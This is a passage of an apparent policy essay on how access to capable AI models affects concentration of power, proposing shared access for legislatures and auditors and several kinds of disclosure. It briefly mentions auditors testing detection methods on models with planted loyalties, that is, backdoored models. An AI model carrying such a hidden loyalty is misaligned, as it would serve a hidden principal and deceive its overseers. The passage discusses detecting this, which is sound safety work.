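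The best policy probably differs by capability. Restricting expert help with dangerous viruses does little to concentrate political power, because courts, journalists and opposition parties don't need it to hold a government to account. Restricting the best models for hacking, surveillance and planning concentrates power more. A developer could give legislatures, independent auditors and several competing institutions access to these models without offering it to everyone. This would preserve more checks on power than keeping the models internal, which some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want, and it would help attackers less than publishing the weights.

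Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Companies could regularly tell an independent body how far ahead their internal models are of their public ones, since a lead of a few months is much less worrying than one of several years. Auditors could test their methods on models with planted loyalties, with the same limited access that a government customer has. Armed forces could publish how often officers overrule bad AI advice in exercises. They could also report which jobs AI has taken over from people who could have refused an order.
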